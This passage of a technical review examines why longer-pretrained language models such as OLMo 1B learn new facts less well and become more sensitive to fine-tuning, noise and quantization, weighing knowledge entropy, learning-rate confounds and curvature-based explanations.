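Averaging over a corpus hides how many vectors the model uses for any one token. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, and each activates only one of the four vectors, a different one for each kind. The averages are equal and the entropy is at its maximum, yet every token uses a single vector. In the Wikipedia model, one input activated only 10 to 50 percent of the 4,096 entries in a layer. *BitSparse* (2026) tracked this kind of sparsity while training a model with 162 million weights, and the share of coefficients equal to zero rose quickly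 from about 50 percent to 82 percent. That narrowing is much larger than any measured with knowledge entropy, and it can happen without changing knowledge entropy.

### How large the fall is

Knowledge entropy falls steadily over pretraining in OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and Pythia 1.4B, and it falls most in the last layer. For OLMo 1B, the plotted values drop from roughly 143.9 to 143.3. The maximum is 16 × ln 8,192, or 144.17, which the model would reach if it used all 8,192 memory vectors in each of its 16 layers equally.

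| OLMo 1B | Maximum | High end of plot | Low end of plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge entropy | 144.17 | 143.9 | 143.3 |
| Share of the maximum | 100% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Average per layer | 9.011 | 8.994 | 8.956 |
| Effective vectors per layer | 8,192 | about 8,050 | about 7,760 |

By this measure, the share of its memory vectors that the model uses falls from 98 to 95 percent. The calculation assumes natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the effective numbers would be far lower, about 510 and 497, and the proportional fall would be under 3 percent instead of just under 4.

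The small size of the change is not enough reason to dismiss it. First, an average over 16 layers can hide a large change in one of them. If the whole drop of 0.6 came from the last layer, that layer's effective number would fall by 45 percent. Second, entropy is insensitive near its maximum. When the vectors' average coefficients differ only slightly, entropy falls short of its maximum by about half the square of their relative spread. On that approximation, the typical spread within a layer grows from about 19 percent of the mean to about 33 percent. The coefficients become noticeably less equal, but a vector that is a third less active than average is still far from inactive.

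Models can also work well with far more inactive neurons than this, at least in ordinary use. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) trained models with a penalty on feed-forward activity. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30 percent of the neurons (the memory entries) were inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens, with no evident harm to benchmark performance. The experiment did not test how well those models learn new facts afterwards, which is what the entropy explanation is about.

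### From uneven use to worse learning

The causal argument starts from the gradient. A memory vector affects the layer's output in proportion to its coefficient, so for a single token

gradient on vᵢ = mᵢ × gradient on the layer's output

Kim and colleagues reason from there as follows:

1. Late in pretraining, a smaller group of vectors has large coefficients on most text.
2. These vectors receive the largest gradients during further training, so they change the most.
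3. New facts therefore go mainly into vectors that the model already uses heavily, and the changes damage the older knowledge there.
4. The next batches of new text change the same vectors again and erase some of the facts that the model has just learned.

The argument explains both weaker learning and greater forgetting, and it fits the finding that late checkpoints lost facts they had seen only once. But its second step holds only for plain gradient descent. Kim and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides the average gradient by its recent size. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), which introduced the underlying method, shows that a constant change in gradient scale cancels out. If a gradient is always ten times as large, the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold and the update stays the same.

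The uneven toy layer shows how much this matters. In this example, the gradient on one component of the output stays at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.001, and there is no weight decay.

| | Coefficient 2.8 | Coefficient 0.4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient on the memory vector | 1.4 | 0.2 | 7 |
| Step, plain gradient descent | 0.0014 | 0.0002 | 7 |
| Resulting change in the output | 0.00392 | 0.00008 | 49 |
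| Step, AdamW | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Resulting change in the output | 0.0028 | 0.0004 | 7 |

With AdamW, both vectors move equally far, but the heavily used one still accounts for most of the change in the output, because the layer multiplies each vector's change by its coefficient. This supports a weaker version of the argument, that late in pretraining somewhat more of the effect of further training would come through the most heavily used vectors. Real gradients are also noisy. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) describes the direction of each step as set by the sign of the gradient, and its length by how much the gradient varies relative to its size. A vector that the model uses only occasionally would have an erratic gradient and take shorter steps, but weak activity would not shorten a vector's steps if it were regular.

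The fourth step also requires more than concentrated updates. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) deliberately concentrated updates and got less forgetting. They replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3B model with a memory of a million slots, then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts while changing at most 500 slots per training step. Its score on a separate question-answering test fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they trained all the weights of a standard model. The result depended on choosing slots that the model uses heavily on the new text but rarely on general pretraining text. When they chose the same number of slots based only on heavy use on the new text, the model learned about as much but forgot more.

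That comparison supports part of the entropy explanation, since changing vectors that serve many purposes did more damage than changing specialized ones. It also shows that spreading updates evenly doesn't protect old knowledge. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added such a memory to an already trained Qwen model with half a billion weights. They again selected slots by how unusual their use was and found little forgetting. In both studies the memory was a special component, used far more sparsely than OLMo's feed-forward layers, so the numbers don't apply to OLMo.

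### Correlations within a single run

Across the OLMo checkpoints, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between knowledge entropy and acquisition, and of −0.96 between knowledge entropy and forgetting. The accompanying p-values are consistent with a sample of about ten checkpoints. These correlations are weak evidence about cause. Elapsed training time would correlate with acquisition and forgetting about as strongly, because any two quantities that drift in one direction during a run will correlate strongly with each other.

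The table below compares the four 1B checkpoints from the previous section. The second and third rows are calculated from the checkpoints' acquisition and forgetting scores in the main setting, with the learning rate estimated from a cosine schedule.

| Quantity at the checkpoint | Correlation with acquisition | Correlation with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge entropy | 0.94 | −0.96 |
| Pretraining tokens processed | −0.94 | 0.99 |
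| Pretraining learning rate | 0.91 | −0.98 |

The rows use different numbers of checkpoints, so small differences between their correlations are not meaningful. All three quantities track the decline about equally well, so the correlations give no reason to prefer entropy. In *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a measure from a different part of the network, how narrowly the attention heads focus, also tracked the loss of learning ability in a waiting model, with a correlation of 0.93.

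In Pythia 1.4B, knowledge entropy fell while acquisition rose, which is evidence that falling entropy is not enough by itself to make a model learn new facts worse. Kim and colleagues think this happened because the network was still partly random. If so, entropy predicts learning only after some unspecified point in training.

The other case is OLMo 1B at the lower learning rate of 0.0001. The four starting checkpoints were the same as at the higher rate, and so was the entropy of each, yet the earliest one learned the least. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the updates to all memory vectors alike, so it should not remove a disadvantage that comes from how the updates are distributed. If overwriting becomes serious only when updates are large, then their size matters at least as much as their concentration. Forgetting still rose from checkpoint to checkpoint at the lower rate, so the entropy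 explanation fits the forgetting results better than the learning results.

### Making inactive vectors active again

Correlations within a run can't separate entropy from everything else that changes, so Kim and colleagues changed it directly. Their procedure alters the final OLMo 1B checkpoint before any further training:

1. Average the size of every coefficient over a sample of text, as for knowledge entropy.
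2. In each layer, select the half of the coefficients with the lowest averages.
3. Multiply the key weights that produce them, so that these coefficients grow. An amplifying factor sets the strength of the increase.
4. Give the altered model the usual further training and measure acquisition and forgetting.

The third step works cleanly in OLMo because each coefficient is the product of two terms, one of which is the input multiplied by a row of weights, so tripling that row triples the coefficient for every input.

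The altered checkpoint acquired more new knowledge and forgot less than the unaltered one. This result is the best evidence for the entropy explanation, since the two models had the same pretraining and the same further training. It also shows that changing only the feed-forward layers can partly reverse the last checkpoint's loss of ability.

The scaling did not, however, bring the last checkpoint back to the level of the middle one. If uneven use were the whole cause, evening it out should have closed most of the gap. This result doesn't settle the question, because making a neglected vector more active doesn't make its contents useful. The same procedure made the results worse for earlier checkpoints. Those checkpoints had less to gain because their spread was already more even, but the worse results also show that the scaling itself does some harm.

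Some of those side effects make the gain harder to interpret. Multiplying half the coefficients changes the output of every feed-forward layer and gives the layers above unfamiliar inputs, so the model's predictions change before it processes any new tokens. Both measures divide by the starting score, so this initial damage can look like an improvement. If the scaling cut benchmark accuracy from 64.6 to 60 and the model still ended at 52, forgetting would drop from 19.5 to 13.3 percent, although the final model would be no better. Ruling this out requires the scores at the end of training.

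The scaling also changes how strongly the model responds to training. Once a coefficient has tripled, the same AdamW step in its memory vector moves the layer's output three times as far. The procedure therefore increases how much change the scaled half of the layer can produce, as well as shifting change away from the busiest vectors. The enlarged rows of weights also change less in proportion to their size, and weight decay shrinks them by a larger amount. Any of these effects could alter learning independently of entropy. Scaling up a random half of the coefficients by the same factors would help to separate them. If that worked as well, the selection of inactive vectors could not be the reason.

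### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the knowledge entropy measurements or the reactivation experiment. In the closest later test, *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied which neurons matter for facts. They followed OLMo 7B through 600,000 steps using 906 word pairs covering 12 simple relations, such as country and capital. At each checkpoint, they scored each neuron by how much its contribution raised the log probability of the right answer and listed the top 1 percent.

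The overlap between these lists at neighboring checkpoints (the share of neurons on either list that appear on both) peaked at 10.2 percent around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9 percent by the end. Chance would give about 0.5 percent. If the model were settling on a fixed group of memory vectors, the lists should have become more alike. In OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only a few of its many small feed-forward networks, the overlap rose to 44.2 percent.

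The set of important neurons in OLMo kept changing while knowledge entropy fell. This weakens the idea that the model stores its knowledge in an increasingly fixed set of neurons, but it does not contradict the entropy measurements, because a neuron can be very active on average without helping with these particular facts. But Wang and colleagues also found that OLMo depended heavily on whichever neurons were important at the time. Switching off the top 1 percent in the feed-forward layers cut its score on the relations by about 96 percent, against 35 percent for OLMoE. Further training that disturbed those few neurons could do a lot of damage, however active the others were on average.

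Broader research on plasticity gives reason to be cautious about any single internal measure. *Local Redundancy* (2026) found that several common measures, including the share of dormant neurons and the size of the weights, correlate poorly with performance on later tasks. It did not test knowledge entropy, and because it proposes its own measure, its comparison may be biased against the older ones. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* also tracked dormant units and collapsed attention heads, but did not find that either explains the loss.

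Watts and colleagues favor the main rival explanation, which is sharpness. This explanation does not depend on which memory vectors are active, and it applies to attention weights as much as to feed-forward weights.

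## Fine-tuning after shorter and longer pretraining

Springer, Goyal and colleagues found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that OLMo 1B did worse after instruction fine-tuning if it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2.3 trillion, although the later checkpoint was the better base model. They use the term catastrophic overtraining for cases where pretraining beyond some number of tokens, the inflection point, makes a model worse after it is modified. They attribute it to progressive sensitivity, meaning that a weight change of fixed size does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained. The evidence for growing sensitivity is much broader than the evidence for catastrophic overtraining, which rests mainly on OLMo 1B and on models with fewer than 100 million weights.

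### Released checkpoints

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 1B, OLMo 2 7B and Amber 7B. They used three kinds of data:

- Anthropic-HH has 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They trained only on the preferred answers.
- TULU is a mixture of 490,000 instructions with answers, from which they drew 200,000 at random.
- LLaVA teaches a language model to answer questions about images. It first trains a small module that connects the language model to a vision model, and then trains the whole language model.

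For the two instruction datasets, the main score was AlpacaEval, in which a stronger model judges which of two answers is better. The usual opponent is GPT-4, but a 1B model would lose to it almost every time, so the opponent here was a fine-tuned copy of the same model. The win rates therefore can't be compared between models. General benchmarks, such as ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag, measured how much of its earlier ability each model kept.

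The learning rate was chosen separately for each checkpoint. On the instruction data, it was whichever of seven rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0002, gave the best AlpacaEval score. This avoids a weakness of the main invented-facts experiment, which used the same rate for every checkpoint. But the rates tried are widely spaced, with a fivefold jump between 0.00001 and 0.00005, so a checkpoint whose best rate lies in that gap would look worse than it is.

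OLMo 1B improved steadily as a base model throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, the picture was different:

| Fine-tuning data | Skill that the data teach | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | up to 3% lower at 3 trillion tokens than at 2.3 trillion | about 2% lower, back to the level of the 1.5-trillion checkpoint |
| TULU | declines beyond about 2.5 trillion | declines beyond about 2.5 trillion |
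| LLaVA | keeps improving | PIQA declines; on others the loss from fine-tuning grows |

The declines, averaged over three fine-tuning runs, are small. They matter mainly because developers expect extra pretraining to help, and here the last 700 billion tokens made results worse. The LLaVA result also shows that a late checkpoint can be the best at learning a new skill but poor at keeping old ones.

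As in the invented-facts sweep, later checkpoints had lower learning rates, a confound that Springer and colleagues acknowledge. The confound is large in the most important comparison, between OLMo 1B at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoint had processed 30 percent more text, but the learning rate had also fallen from about 23 to about 10 percent of its peak.

The effect did not appear in the 7B OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, and the paper's summary of the cases it found lists only OLMo 1B. This would be expected if either tokens per weight or the learning rate determines the inflection point, so it favors neither explanation. OLMo 1B reached its inflection point at about 2,500 tokens per weight. A 7B model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to match that, and at 3 trillion it has had a little over 400 tokens per weight. The larger model's learning rate had also decayed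 less. OLMo 2 7B follows a cosine schedule planned for 5 trillion tokens, so at 3 trillion its rate is still about 40 percent of the peak, assuming a floor of a tenth of the peak. OLMo 1B's rate was about 18 percent of its peak when its decline began.

### An earlier sweep that found a plateau

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 1B spread evenly over its pretraining. They trained separate models to summarize articles, write questions, recognize paraphrases, and judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 6,000 examples for each task. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on TULU instructions.

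In their experiments, fine-tuning did not help at any checkpoint on tasks that the base model had learned during pretraining, such as HellaSwag. It helped at every checkpoint on tasks that the model never learned during pretraining, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On these tasks, later checkpoints scored no better than early ones before fine-tuning, but they scored better afterwards. This benefit of longer pretraining, visible only after fine-tuning, grew until about step 424,000, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and then levelled off.

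Sun and Dredze measured forgetting as the average relative change in score on tasks other than the one a model was fine-tuned on. Models tuned on classification lost 61 percent of their score on tasks that require writing text, while models tuned on writing tasks kept their classification scores. Sun and Dredze saw this pattern at every stage of pretraining and did not report that late checkpoints forgot more.

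A plateau after 1.8 trillion tokens and a small decline after 2.5 trillion could be two parts of the same curve. Sun and Dredze did not repeat their fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, so they could easily have missed a decline of 2 or 3 percent. Their learning rate for instruction tuning, 0.000002, was also near the bottom of the range that Springer and colleagues tried, and gentle fine-tuning should reveal less of any added sensitivity. The two studies nearly agree that roughly the last 40 percent of OLMo 1B's pretraining did little or nothing to improve the fine-tuned model.

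### A more gradual switch to the new data

The decline in OLMo 1B has held up in an independent test. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned its checkpoints on Anthropic-HH and TULU, with three runs per setting, and found that ordinary fine-tuning again gave worse results after longer pretraining. They then changed how fine-tuning begins. Instead of switching at once from general text to instructions, they trained on a weighted sum of the two losses:

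combined loss = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × instruction loss

The weight α rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then stays there. At α = 0.25, the pretraining loss has three quarters of the total weight. Once α reaches 1, the model trains only on instructions, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

With this change, performance held steady or rose with longer pretraining. The best result on TULU came from the last checkpoint, which should have been the most overtrained. Constant replay, which mixes a fixed share of pretraining text into the data throughout fine-tuning, also reduced the decline. Patil and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overtraining depends partly on how the transition from pretraining to fine-tuning is made.

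The last checkpoint could therefore still become a good instruction-following model, but ordinary fine-tuning failed to make use of its advantage. Both remedies require extra computation and pretraining text. Most users of a finished model don't have that text, although they might substitute similar public text. Patil and colleagues tried only three learning rates.

### Adding random noise to small models

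To remove the difference in final learning rates, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights, not counting token embeddings. They trained each size separately on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens of web text from C4. Every run had its own cosine learning-rate schedule, which peaked at 0.0003 and ended at zero. The longest 30M run used about 4,300 tokens per weight, more than OLMo 1B's roughly 3,000.

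Their simplest test involves no further training. They add a random number to every weight:

new weight = old weight + γ × random noise

The factor γ sets the overall strength of the noise, which also varies by layer in proportion to the spread of that layer's weights before pretraining began. For a given γ, models of the same size therefore get the same amount of noise, however long they were pretrained. The effect is measured by how much worse the model then predicts held-out C4 text.

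For any fixed γ, the damage grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. This is the most direct evidence of progressive sensitivity, because the noise doesn't depend on the new data, the optimizer or the fine-tuning learning rate. But weights change in size during pretraining. If a layer's weights shrank, the same noise would be larger relative to them, which would cause some of the extra damage.

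Longer pretraining also improves the model that fine-tuning starts from, so growing damage doesn't necessarily make the final model worse. An invented example shows how the two effects combine. All entries except the token counts are losses, so lower is better.

| Pretraining tokens (billions) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.46 | 3.40 |
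| Damage from strong noise | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| **After strong noise** | 4.10 | 3.93 | 3.83 | **3.79** | 3.81 | 3.89 |
| Damage from weak noise | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| **After weak noise** | 4.02 | 3.83 | 3.69 | 3.59 | 3.53 | **3.50** |

Up to 32 billion pretraining tokens, each doubling lowers the base model's loss by more than it adds to the damage from strong noise. The next doubling lowers the base model's loss by 0.08 but adds 0.10 to the damage. The loss after strong noise is therefore U-shaped, with its lowest point at 32 billion tokens. Weak noise also does more damage to longer-trained models, but within this range the added damage stays smaller than the improvement in the base model.

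Springer and colleagues found this pattern in their 30M model. As pretraining continued, the loss after adding noise first fell and then rose, and with stronger noise the rise began after fewer tokens. A model can therefore become more sensitive throughout pretraining without ever showing catastrophic overtraining, if later modifications are small enough.

The measure they call perplexity is probably the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. In one set of plots they leave out learning rates that push it above 6, and a perplexity below 6 on web text would be far too low for a 30M model.

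### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Fine-tuning moves weights in particular directions, so it could affect a model differently than noise does. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on ten datasets, including mathematics problems, Python code, film reviews and questions about social situations. They used 27 learning rates from 0.000004 to 0.006. At each rate, they compared models with different amounts of pretraining.

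A fixed learning rate is meant to stand in for fixed noise. This was checked by measuring the straight-line distance between each model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining. Late checkpoints therefore forgot more even though fine-tuning at the same rate moved their weights about as far as those of early checkpoints.

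At each fixed learning rate, fine-tuning damaged C4 prediction more the longer the model had been pretrained. At high enough rates, this damage outweighed the improvement in the base model, so the C4 loss after fine-tuning was U-shaped, first falling and then rising with more pretraining. The loss on the new task was sometimes U-shaped as well, meaning that past some point, more pretraining also made these models learn the task less well.

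This resembles the invented-facts sweep at its higher learning rates. In both, using the same learning rate for every model may exaggerate the disadvantage of longer-trained ones.

### Fine-tuning at the best learning rate

Springer and colleagues therefore also chose the learning rate separately for each model and dataset, using held-out examples of the new task. For the 30M model, they list the datasets on which heavy pretraining still made things worse:

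| Dataset | New task gets worse | C4 prediction gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | no | yes |
| Starcoder-Python (code) | no | yes |
| SIQA (social situations) | no | no |
| MR (opinions in film reviews) | no | yes |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | yes | yes |
| TREC (types of question) | yes | no |

Tuning thus removes most of the harm to new learning but much less of the extra forgetting. Four of the six datasets show no decline in performance on the new task, but only two show no decline in C4 prediction. The invented-facts sweep shows the same pattern at its lowest learning rate.

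Springer and colleagues explain these results by how fast the best learning rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it stays the same, performance on both the new task and old abilities eventually declines. If it falls slowly, the new task keeps improving while old abilities get worse. If it falls quickly, the smaller updates make up for the model's greater sensitivity, and neither declines. Five of the six datasets fit this explanation. On TREC, only the new task got worse, which matches none of the three cases, so something other than the size of the updates must affect how well long-trained models learn it.

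Springer and colleagues chose learning rates purely for performance on the new task, so a tiny gain there could lead them to pick a rate that did a great deal of damage to other abilities. A lower rate can reduce or postpone the decline in old abilities, but the model then does somewhat worse on the new task. How much worse depends on the dataset, and can't be determined from results at a single chosen rate. In a simplified linear model, they also prove that holding the weights near their starting point delays the inflection point but makes the new task harder to learn.

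### Whether annealing to zero removes the confound

All the small models finish pretraining at a learning rate of zero, so differences in the final rate cannot explain why the longer-trained ones are more sensitive. These experiments improve on the OLMo comparison in that respect, but their learning rate schedules lengthen with the run, so a longer run spends more steps at every learning rate, including very low ones.

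Longer runs spend more time at low learning rates because the schedule scales with run length. Each run warms up for a tenth of its length and then follows a cosine down to zero. During the decay, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about 18 percent of the run, and below a hundredth for about 6 percent.

| Tokens processed late in the decay | Shortest run (4 billion) | Longest run (128 billion) |
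|---|---|---|
| Below a tenth of the peak rate | 0.7 billion | 24 billion |
| Below a hundredth of the peak rate | 0.2 billion | 7 billion |

Annealing every run to zero replaces one confound with another, because the longest run processes almost six times as much text at learning rates below a tenth of the peak as the shortest run processes in total. These experiments would produce the same results whether models became fragile from the number of tokens or from long training at very low learning rates.

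A better design would vary the time spent at a high, constant learning rate and keep the length of the final decay the same. If sensitivity still grew, extra time at low learning rates could not be the reason. Yano and colleagues made the other necessary comparison, between schedules at the same number of tokens. They used 1B models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, which is close to the scale where OLMo 1B began to decline.

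### Rounding the weights

Some of the clearest evidence on this confound comes from quantization, another way of disturbing a model. Developers often quantize a finished model to make it smaller and faster, storing each weight with fewer bits than the 16 usually used in pretraining. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values and a 3-bit weight only eight, so the software rounds each weight to one of the available values, usually after scaling a small group of weights together. Like random noise, this rounding changes the weights without training the model on anything new.

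Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that rounding does more damage after longer pretraining. They trained models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, up to almost 1,000 tokens per weight, and rounded the weights afterwards. They describe the resulting rise in loss by the formula

damage = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of pretraining tokens, N the number of weights and P the number of bits left per weight. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the results. More tokens increase the damage and more weights reduce it. Each bit removed multiplies it by the same factor. Because a and b came out similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per weight.

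The same formula predicts an inflection point. For one model size and one number of bits, the damage can be written as K × D^a, while the part of the base model's loss that more data can reduce is B / D^β. Adding the two and setting the derivative to zero gives the number of tokens with the lowest loss after rounding:

best D = (βB / aK)^(1 / (a + β))

Removing bits makes K larger, so the best number of tokens gets smaller. In the experiments, the smallest models did get worse with more data when they were rounded to few bits. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a longer-trained model packs more information into its weights, so disturbing the weights destroys more. Two of them, Kumar and Raghunathan, also worked on the catastrophic overtraining paper, so the two studies are not fully independent.

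*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found a similar trend in the released Pythia checkpoints. The damage grew with the number of tokens to the power of 0.53, so each doubling of the data increased it by about 45 percent. These checkpoints come from runs with falling learning rates, so the result has the same confound as the OLMo 1B sweep.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) is the most serious challenge to both rounding studies. It covers hundreds of rounded checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining. The most informative model is SmolLM3, a 3B model trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Its rounding damage rose quickly at the start of pretraining, then stayed nearly level for about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. When the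 learning rate began to fall, the damage rose sharply, to well above any earlier level.

They also repeated the experiment of Kumar and colleagues with two learning-rate schedules. With cosine schedules, rounding again damaged models with 70 and 160 million weights more as the number of tokens grew. With warmup-stable-decay, the damage grew more slowly in the 70M model and did not grow in the 160M model, and the base models could also reach a lower loss. In another set of 160M runs, the damage was similar wherever the decay started between about 10 and 100 billion tokens.

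The fine-tuning experiments lack comparisons like these, which show that the growth in sensitivity to rounding found by Kumar and colleagues depends heavily on the schedule, even when every run ends with a decay. Springer and colleagues used the same kind of schedule, so it may also explain part of the growth in sensitivity in their small models. But rounding and fine-tuning change the weights differently, so this needs a direct test.

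The number of tokens may still have some effect. Damage from rounding rose slightly in the small models even at a constant learning rate, and in the 70M model it kept growing under both schedules. The final learning rate doesn't explain everything, since in one comparison Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found less damage after a cosine schedule than after a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In SmolLM3's later training, a stage with longer texts reduced the damage, mid-training greatly increased it, and fine-tuning reduced it again, so sensitivity does not simply increase with every token.

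### Larger models

Rofin and colleagues extended the fine-tuning experiments to more models, mostly with 1 to 3 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model's checkpoints on Anthropic-HH for the same number of steps and measured the drop in accuracy on general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy. In SmolLM3, both this drop and the rounding damage suddenly grew when the pretraining learning rate began to fall.

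SmolLM3 trained at a constant learning rate for about 3,300 tokens per weight, while OLMo 1B began to decline at about 2,500. If tokens per weight alone determined the inflection point, SmolLM3 should have become more fragile well before its learning rate fell. The comparison counts against a fixed limit on tokens per weight, although the two models differ in data and design, and Rofin and colleagues say their evidence is correlational.

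Their measure, the drop in score after fine-tuning, also captures only part of catastrophic overtraining. A model that drops from 70 to 64 has forgotten more than one that drops from 65 to 62, but it still scores higher. A larger drop shows that the later checkpoint is more sensitive to fine-tuning, but catastrophic overtraining also requires it to end up worse than the earlier one.

*EvoLM* (2025) offers weaker support. It pretrained 1B models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The gains shrank quickly at the larger budgets, and the paper says that very long pretraining might make the final models worse. But its largest budget, 320 tokens per weight, is far below the ratio at which OLMo 1B declined, so a decline in these models would mean either that the inflection point came earlier or that something else caused the decline.

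*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested whether a small disturbance during fine-tuning leads a model to a different solution. It compared checkpoints of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. Longer pretraining could make the outcome less stable, and the same happened in models that predict the next token. In small image models, longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable, which suggests that longer training does not make networks less stable in general. A less stable outcome also need not mean a lower final score.

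No published study appears to have found that later checkpoints of a model with more than 8 billion weights end up worse after fine-tuning. The rounding experiments go up to 32 billion weights, with OLMo 2. In that model, the damage from rounding rises gradually during the cosine schedule and steeply during the short decay that follows. But the model was trained on only about 200 tokens per weight, far below the ratio at which OLMo 1B declined. Small models with very long pretraining come closer to that ratio. Kumar and colleagues put Llama 3 8B at about 2,000 tokens per weight, but Meta has not released the intermediate checkpoints needed to test it.

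## Theories of why a longer-trained model is more easily disturbed

Most explanations of progressive sensitivity rely on curvature. The loss rises more steeply around the weights of a longer-trained model, so a change of the same size does more damage. Researchers disagree about why. One theory is that the falling learning rate is the cause. But in a simplified model by Springer and colleagues, sensitivity grows even though the learning rate never falls. A third possibility is that a model with a fixed number of weights runs out of capacity. All three can explain the extra forgetting, but only the last directly predicts that late checkpoints will learn new facts less well.

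### Slope, curvature and the Hessian

The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight. Curvature is how fast that slope changes as the weights move. For a single weight at distance x from the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss,

loss = lowest loss + ½ × a × x²

Here the slope is a × x and the curvature is a. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the bottom raises the loss by 0.005 if the curvature is 1, and by 0.1 if it is 20.

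A model with many weights has a different curvature in each direction, where a direction is a particular combination of changes to all the weights. The Hessian, H, contains the information needed to calculate any of them. It is a square table, and the entry in row i and column j is how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j goes up. For a change Δ to the weights,

curvature along Δ = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

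The top part multiplies each entry of the table by the changes in its two weights and adds the results. ‖Δ‖ is the straight-line distance the weights have moved.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) defines sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the highest curvature in any direction. The average damage from adding random noise of equal strength to every weight depends instead on the average curvature over all directions. Fine-tuning moves the weights in one particular direction, and the curvature there may be far from both the maximum and the average. A model can therefore become much more sensitive to noise but only slightly more sensitive to a given kind of fine-tuning.

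### Forgetting as distance squared times curvature

Suppose further training leaves the weights at a distance s from where pretraining ended. If s is small, then

new loss on old text ≈ old loss + slope × s + ½ × curvature × s²

with slope and curvature taken along the line between the two points. Watts and colleagues leave out the slope term, because long pretraining usually makes the gradient small. What remains is the second-order estimate:

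forgetting ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature

An invented example shows how the two factors work.

| | Distance | Curvature | Estimated forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Curvature doubles | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Distance halves | 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Both | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Forgetting is proportional to the curvature and to the square of the distance, so shortening the distance by 29 percent cancels a doubling of the curvature.

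In Springer and colleagues' small models, the length of pretraining hardly affected this distance at a fixed fine-tuning learning rate. If the estimate holds, the longer-trained models must forget more because of higher curvature.

Watts and colleagues checked the estimate in models with 60 million weights, which they had pretrained on 12 to 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on computer code. For each run, they used the actual change in the weights to predict the loss on pretraining text, then compared the prediction with the measured loss. The prediction was usually too high. It was close for models with little pretraining and for low fine-tuning learning rates, and became less accurate as the amount of pretraining or the fine-tuning learning rate increased. Among models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, it was most accurate for those with the highest peak learning rates.

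Further from the starting point, then, the loss rises less than it would in a perfect bowl. The estimate is least accurate for heavily pretrained models, which is a problem because those are the models whose forgetting the theory is supposed to explain. Watts and colleagues treat the estimate as a rough upper limit on forgetting, but a loose upper limit can fall without any change in forgetting. Curvature along the fine-tuning direction did increase with pretraining, so the theory gets the sign of the effect right, though not its size.

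Kim and colleagues' results for OLMo 1B also fall short of the estimate. Raising the learning rate of further training from 0.0001 to 0.0004 should multiply forgetting by 16 if distance is proportional to the learning rate. Forgetting grew only 2.7 to 4.4 times, depending on the checkpoint. The comparison is rough because they measured forgetting by benchmark accuracy, which doesn't change in proportion to loss.

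The slope term matters when the new training data include old text. An update can then also point downhill on the old text, so a short step lowers the old loss and only a longer one raises it. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues measured how large the learning rate could be before a single step raised the old loss, using the 7B OLMo 2 model and a mixture of mathematics and pretraining text. From this they predicted that a mixture with about 70 percent pretraining text would allow the highest learning rate without harming any of the tasks they tested.

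They then trained the model on a billion tokens with different mixtures and learning rates. The best compromise used about 60 percent pretraining text, close to the prediction. But scores on school mathematics improved most with little pretraining text and a learning rate above the limit, which made the training steps too large to protect general knowledge.

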